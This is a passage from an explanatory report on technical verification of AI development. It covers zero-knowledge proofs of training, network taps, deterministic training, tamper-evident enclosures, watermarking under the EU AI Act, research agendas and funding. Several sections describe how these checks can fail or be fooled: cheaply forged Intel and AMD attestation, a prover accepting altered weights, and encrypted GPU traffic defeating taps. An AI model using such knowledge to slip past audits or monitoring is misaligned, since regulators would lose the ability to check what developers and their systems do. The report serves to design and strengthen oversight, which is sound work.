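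A lack of agreed standards makes it risky to invest early. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one format for signed models but discusses several alternatives, and it warns that companies will have to deal with partners who use different formats or none. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined required a record of the data used to guide a model's compression, although changing those data changes the result. Official guidance can also arrive late. According to DLA Piper (2026), the European Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 of the EU AI Act on 20 July 2026, which left companies 13 days to apply them before the duties began.

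Standards also have to be updated as models and software change. Six of the seven GGUF files that Liu and Tsai reproduced came from a recent version of a common compression program. The one they couldn't reproduce came from an older version, whose results also depend on the publisher's type of processor. Models from different families also needed different settings that their publishers hadn't mentioned. Other methods work only with certain types of model. The prover FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models, while the first version of Peigné and colleagues' training checks would exclude them. A company may therefore spend a year adopting a method that doesn't work with its next model.

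Finally, auditors have to understand what a successful check means. Even a watermark, which is much simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, is easy to misread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a detector may flag text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. A teacher could easily take such a flag as evidence of cheating. Similarly, an auditor could see a valid proof and wrongly assume that the committed model is the one that passed its safety tests. Auditors need someone who can tell them exactly what the proof covers, though they don't need to be able to build a prover themselves.

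### What the law asks for

Most AI safety law relies on documents. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document them, evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission can demand information and access to a model, so it can check what developers tell it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Neither law requires cryptographic proof that the documents are true.

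If a written report satisfies the regulator, a developer's expected penalty for not having a proof is zero, however good provers become. The developer might still want a proof to defend itself against accusations of lying, but that benefit is uncertain and may be years away.

Article 50 is an exception because it requires a technical result, though it doesn't specify an algorithm. The marks must be machine-readable and, as far as technically feasible, effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) argues that Article 50 and the California act are together creating a de facto global standard for labelling AI content. Anthropic's decision to watermark text worldwide fits this view, since running one system is cheaper than maintaining a separate one for Europe.

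### The case for and against mandates

The figures for signing suggest that mandates increase adoption. Maven Central required signatures and got them for 97.1 percent of files, while no site that left the choice to developers got more than 1 percent. The sites differ in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap, but no other difference seems likely to explain most of it. Watermarking shows a similar pattern. OpenAI had a working system for years without releasing it, and Anthropic announced one as soon as the law required it. Google, however, was already watermarking images and videos before the requirement took effect.

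David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator its March audit confirmed that nobody can take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the platforms did label more content in March than in October. But by March the platforms had been making such promises for about two years, and Instagram still failed to label most of the images.

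The main argument against mandates is that they can lock in a poor method. Maven Central is also evidence for this. Its signing rule dates from 2005 and relies on long-lived keys that developers have to manage themselves, and more than a quarter of its signatures in 2023 weren't valid. Newer systems avoid many of these problems by issuing short-lived certificates. PyPI had no such rule, so it could abandon its old signatures when hardly anyone used them.

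Requiring a specific method by law is riskier when methods are changing quickly. If a law had required the best zero-knowledge prover of 2024, developers would now have to use a prover with far higher overhead than the latest ones. A law that relied on attestation from Intel or AMD would have been in force when researchers learned to forge that attestation cheaply. Companies that had met the requirement would also have had less reason to look for better methods.

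The law can avoid much of this danger by stating what an outsider must be able to check and leaving the method open, as Article 50 largely does. However, companies can then meet the requirement with a weak method, and regulators need enough expertise to notice. A specific rule already seems justified for the cheapest steps. Requiring developers to publish a signed commitment to each model they test and release would cost very little and wouldn't tie anyone to a particular prover. An auditor could check the commitment later with the best method then available, but nobody can create a trustworthy commitment for a model years after its release.

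## Research that would lower the barriers

Three research agendas cover much of the remaining technical work. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed 14 challenges in verifying international agreements on AI. In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues listed 13 open problems in proving training runs, and in November, Xia and colleagues listed seven in making zero-knowledge proofs of AI practical. The table sorts these 34 items by the barrier that solving each would lower.

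| Barrier | Baker and colleagues | Peigné and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | None | Shortcuts for floating-point matrix products; fewer equations per multiplication; faster deterministic attention | Number formats; committing first and proving later; committing to data as it crosses the network; dividing proofs among different chips; matching commitments to hardware |
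| Engineering difficulty | Security features in chips, and ways to check chip designs and software; network taps, analysis of their data, and trusted clusters; sensors, models of expected power use, tests for deceptive code and data, and tamper-proof enclosures | Proofs of the backward pass; support for several GPU types; open taps; mapping traffic to values; traffic inside servers; hardware faults; mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across sites | Keeping the guarantee intact as proofs get faster |
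| Adoption | Getting secure designs into leading chips; funding; pilots; attack exercises | A converter from ordinary training code | Shared benchmarks |

Only six of the 34 items concern adoption, although weak incentives discourage the use of even methods that need almost no computing. Baker and colleagues list no items on computing requirements because their approaches rely mainly on hardware and people rather than proofs. They also omit research that could produce easily abused technology, such as better lie detectors.

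### Number formats that suit both GPUs and proofs

Most provers convert a finished floating-point model to integers, which makes the model slightly worse. Xia and colleagues suggest always running the model in integers. The GPU's matrix circuits would then produce most of the witness as a by-product of ordinary use.

This works only if every sum stays below the prime that the proof uses. With 8-bit integers, a sum of 4,096 products is at most 127 × 127 × 4,096, or about 66 million, well below Sable's prime of about 2.1 billion. With 12-bit integers, the sum can reach 17 billion, so the prover must use a larger field or split the numbers, and both take time. Yet Xia and colleagues report that it is at 12-bit precision that small language models keep their outputs close to the original.

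Nobody knows whether integer formats are accurate enough for training large models. To find out, a developer would have to train a large model in integers and show that it runs as fast as the same model trained in floating point and scores as well on standard tests. A second group would then have to reproduce the measured proving overhead on the integer model.

Peigné and colleagues would rather keep floating-point arithmetic and find a way to check it with less computation. With exact numbers, a verifier can check that a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B by picking a random list of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For a typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, this takes about 1,600 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. But rounding makes the two results differ slightly even when the trainer is honest, so the test rejects correct work.

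A proof system that tolerates rounding errors would need an error limit that separates rounding from cheating, and commitments that stay secure when values are only approximately correct. Peigné and colleagues estimate that such a system would reduce the main computation in proving by a factor of 10 to 100. They would also accept a proof that no such system exists, since researchers could then concentrate on reducing the number of equations for each multiplication and addition from about 90 to their target of 30 to 50.

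### Reusable weight commitments

A prover such as FlashProve commits to a model's weights only once, but each new proof still has to open that commitment. Xia and colleagues propose merging the openings for many requests or training steps into fewer, larger ones.

Merging would speed up proofs noticeably for short texts but hardly at all for long ones. In proofs of one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the fixed weights took 11.5 of 38 seconds (30 percent) with 64 tokens and 11.5 of 253 seconds (about 5 percent) with 2,048 tokens. Success should be measured by a lower total time per proof on a stated model, because a faster opening step may leave the total almost unchanged.

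For training, Xia and colleagues favour committing during the run and proving only a sample of it later, as in Peigné and colleagues' design. They cite a fine-tuning system that commits in the same way but re-runs the sample in trusted hardware instead of proving it. It has an overhead of 11 to 36 percent and stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples for a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a million examples would require roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

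Network cards could take over some of this work by hashing data as it passes between machines. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to a model's values this way. To be useful, such a design would have to keep the total overhead of a full pre-training run below 10 percent, including storage and the network cards.

### Deterministic training

Deterministic training is slower mostly because, in the backward pass of attention, groups of GPU threads have to wait for one another to add their results in a fixed order. DASH, a recent scheduling method, runs deterministic attention 1.28 times as fast as before. If the same speedup applied to the worst case Peigné and colleagues report, the slowdown would fall from 82 to about 42 percent.

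They want it below 5 percent for texts of about 8,000 tokens or more. Communication between GPUs also has to be deterministic. A convincing demonstration would involve training a model on hundreds of GPUs, splitting individual matrix products among them, and letting an outside group reproduce randomly chosen steps bit for bit.

### Matching network traffic to the model's values

The bytes a network tap records are hard to match to the model's values because of how GPUs add up their results. Suppose three servers have computed 2, 5 and 4 as their contributions to the change in one weight, and all of them need the sum.

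1. Server A sends 2 to server B.
2. B adds its own 5 and sends 7 to server C.
3. C adds its own 4 and gets 11, which it sends back around the ring.

The tap captures 2, 7 and 11. The 7 is a partial sum, so the auditor can check it only by knowing which server added what, and in which order. The order and layout depend on settings in Nvidia's communication software. Each packet carries serial numbers and checksums that the tap must strip out before hashing.

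Peigné and colleagues see three possible solutions. Researchers could maintain their own version of Nvidia's software with a documented format, but they would have to update it whenever Nvidia changed the original. They could instead insert a small signed program that sends the tap a standardised copy of each message, though this would add some memory traffic. Or Nvidia could add an official mode with a fixed format, which would spare everyone else the maintenance but require Nvidia's cooperation.

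An independent team should be able to take the tap's hashes from a real run and match every sampled value using only the public description of the format. Peigné and colleagues also want the tap to have an open design and a formal proof that its circuits are correct.

Baker and colleagues set the harder goal of showing from the traffic that a cluster ran *only* the declared work. They also note that taps are useless if the GPUs encrypt their traffic and the owner doesn't share the key. The newest confidential GPUs encrypt it, so adopting trusted hardware could make a data centre harder to monitor.

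### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Both extensions depend on a proof of the backward pass. Peigné and colleagues set a modest target, a proof for a transformer with at least a million parameters. Kaizen has already proved training steps for an image classifier ten times that size, but it did so over a finite field, while the new proof would have to match the GPU's floating-point results exactly. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a finished model's test score instead of its training.

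In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router decides which experts process each token, so the trainer can't describe the whole computation in advance. The trainer would have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove that the router picked the highest-scoring experts. The training specification would also need a rule for breaking ties. The router's choices also determine which servers exchange data, which makes the traffic even harder to interpret.

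The compute needed for a proof depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, spread over eight experts. Peigné and colleagues expect that proving one of its training steps would take much less compute than for a dense model with a trillion parameters, but more than for one with 32 billion. FlashProve can already prove inference for mixture-of-experts models. The next milestone is a proof of a complete training step that includes the router's choices and matches the recorded traffic.

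For reinforcement learning, the trainer has to commit to the random seeds, so that the committed model always generates the same answers, and then prove how it scored those answers. If another AI model assigns the scores, the trainer has to account for that model's training too. *VRMaaS* (2026) is about verifiable versions of such scoring models.

Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed program can check each answer. This work would succeed if it produced a proof covering one full training cycle on a named model, from the answer to its score to the resulting change to the weights.

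### Enclosures that reveal tampering

The cheap attacks on trusted hardware all require physical access to the machine, so *AViD Workshop 2026* calls for enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. One established method, used in devices that protect banks' cryptographic keys, is to surround the electronics with a mesh of fine wires. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, its electrical properties change, which triggers the device to erase its secrets.

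An AI server is much harder to enclose than a bank's key store because it gives off far more heat, has many fast cables and needs repairs. Baker and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which a sealed server stops working unless it receives confirmation that its owner is following the rules. This would deter hidden data centres, but whoever controlled the confirmation could shut down another country's machines. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

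An enclosure's designers can't show that it is secure by testing it themselves. In a credible test, a hostile team would get several copies of the enclosure, months of time and a large budget, and the testers would count how many intrusions went unnoticed. The budget should far exceed the $1,000 that researchers needed to build a device for attacking Intel's and AMD's chips. If the enclosure survived one such test, that would be only weak evidence that it could withstand a state's attack, but a failure would prove that it isn't secure.

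Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots first, then bringing in elite attackers, and manufacturing the hardware last. The attackers could be recruited, for example, through an international competition run by NIST or with help from intelligence agencies. This order makes sense because few people can attack hardware at that level, and they shouldn't spend their time on flaws that an ordinary test would find.

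### Timescales

Peigné and colleagues allow 36 months for a deployable proof of concept, which would end in mid-2029, and say this depends on coordinated progress in several fields. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that verifying rules for data centres could be possible "within a few years" with serious effort, using special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Xia and colleagues give no dates, but put merged openings and shared benchmarks in the near term, new number formats in the medium term, and committing to data in the network in the long term.

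Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about taps. Recording all the traffic between AI chips would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that is proprietary or sits in the same package as the chip. Taps placed further away would capture less traffic, and might only supplement re-running the work. Peigné and colleagues accept this limit for their first version, which can't observe traffic inside a server, so their three-year estimate is for a weaker system than the one Baker and colleagues consider strongest.

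### Benchmarks, audits and trained people

Xia and colleagues found that only three of 20 hardware designs for faster proofs had been tried on a neural network, and none on a language model. Advertised speed-ups can also mislead, because they may apply to only one part of a proof. One system made its sumchecks almost eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. A chip design made commitments up to 264 times faster but a complete proof only 3.85 times faster.

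A shared benchmark would specify the models, text lengths and categories of overhead to measure, so that developers could compare total times. It should also include attempts to cheat. A prover that accepts altered weights, as the public zkLLM code did, should fail the benchmark however fast it is. The benchmark could also include models that have trivial weights but pass as large models, which Xia and colleagues treat as a separate open problem.

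Open code makes such checks possible. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees knew of a hardware security lab that does about 90 percent of its attack exercises on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their designers are more willing to make changes. Independent audits of provers would also be useful. In a good audit, the auditors would examine both the mathematics and the running program, and publish the flaws they found.

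The most useful pilot would run an evaluator's secret tests on a developer's secret model weights, which no trial has yet done. It would succeed if both sides approved the software, neither learned the other's secrets, and they published how long the negotiations took.

It is also hard to find people to do this work. Baker and colleagues consider experience in computer security research especially useful, but in early 2025 little or no work was being done on most of the challenges they listed. Security experts told them that the scenario was unusual because chip designers, cloud companies and users might all conspire against the verifier. Interest has since grown, and over 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop in May 2026. The organisers advertised a week-long hackathon in Cambridge and jobs at three organisations building prototypes. Such events and jobs can attract specialists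 from neighbouring fields, but training new specialists takes years.

### Who pays

Little funding goes directly to verification. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for hardware that could enforce or verify AI rules, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware mechanisms. The start-up Attestable alone raised $20 million.

In 2026, the AViD organisers offered quick research grants, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people founding or joining organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding a team and further money. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers formal verification and privacy-enhancing cryptography, but says the programme is changing focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in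 its third-quarter round.

The larger programmes cover neighbouring subjects:

- Schmidt Sciences offers up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years on understanding and controlling the risks of advanced AI.
- The US agencies DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026. Griffin (2026), writing for a grant-listing site, expects awards of about $750,000 to $3 million for work on interpretability, control and robustness.
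- Amazon (2026) announced 68 awards to researchers at 49 universities, under six calls that included cryptography and automated reasoning. The calls weren't specific to AI safety.

The 2026 grants are too recent to judge. The year's most visible result, FlashProve, came from an AI company's own research, which suggests that developers will pay for methods that also protect their products. They have much less reason to pay for methods that only a regulator or a foreign government would use, so public and philanthropic money probably matters most for those methods.

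### What to do first

Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs argue that only these proofs let a verifier avoid trusting a chip maker. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) objects that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné and colleagues address this by keeping the specification private. The older objection, that proofs take too much computation, now applies mainly to complete training runs.

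Cankaya would start with monitoring equipment that fits existing data centres and add proofs if they mature. This is the better choice if governments might reach an agreement soon, because the equipment is meant to be quick to install. Baker and colleagues point out that devices outside the chip measure imprecisely, so a small amount of undeclared work could escape notice. That small amount matters more as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, so Baker and colleagues expect such devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

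Whistleblower programmes could start even sooner. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a violation involving that many people would be hard to keep secret. But AI is taking over more of the work, so a future project may involve far fewer people who could report a violation.

Ordinary security may deserve priority because a state that can steal a finished model doesn't need a secret training run. Anthropic's experience with misconfigured tests also suggests that companies could prevent many failures with rules they already know. But better security doesn't let outsiders check anything, and developers already have commercial reasons to pay for it. A company that has to choose should probably fix its access controls before it builds a prover. A public funder can do more by supporting work that no company would pay for.

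Some of the research is useful whichever side is right. Auditors need deterministic training whether they re-run a step or ask for a proof of it, and a documented traffic format would let either method use the same network taps. Good enclosures would protect weights, trusted hardware and monitoring devices.
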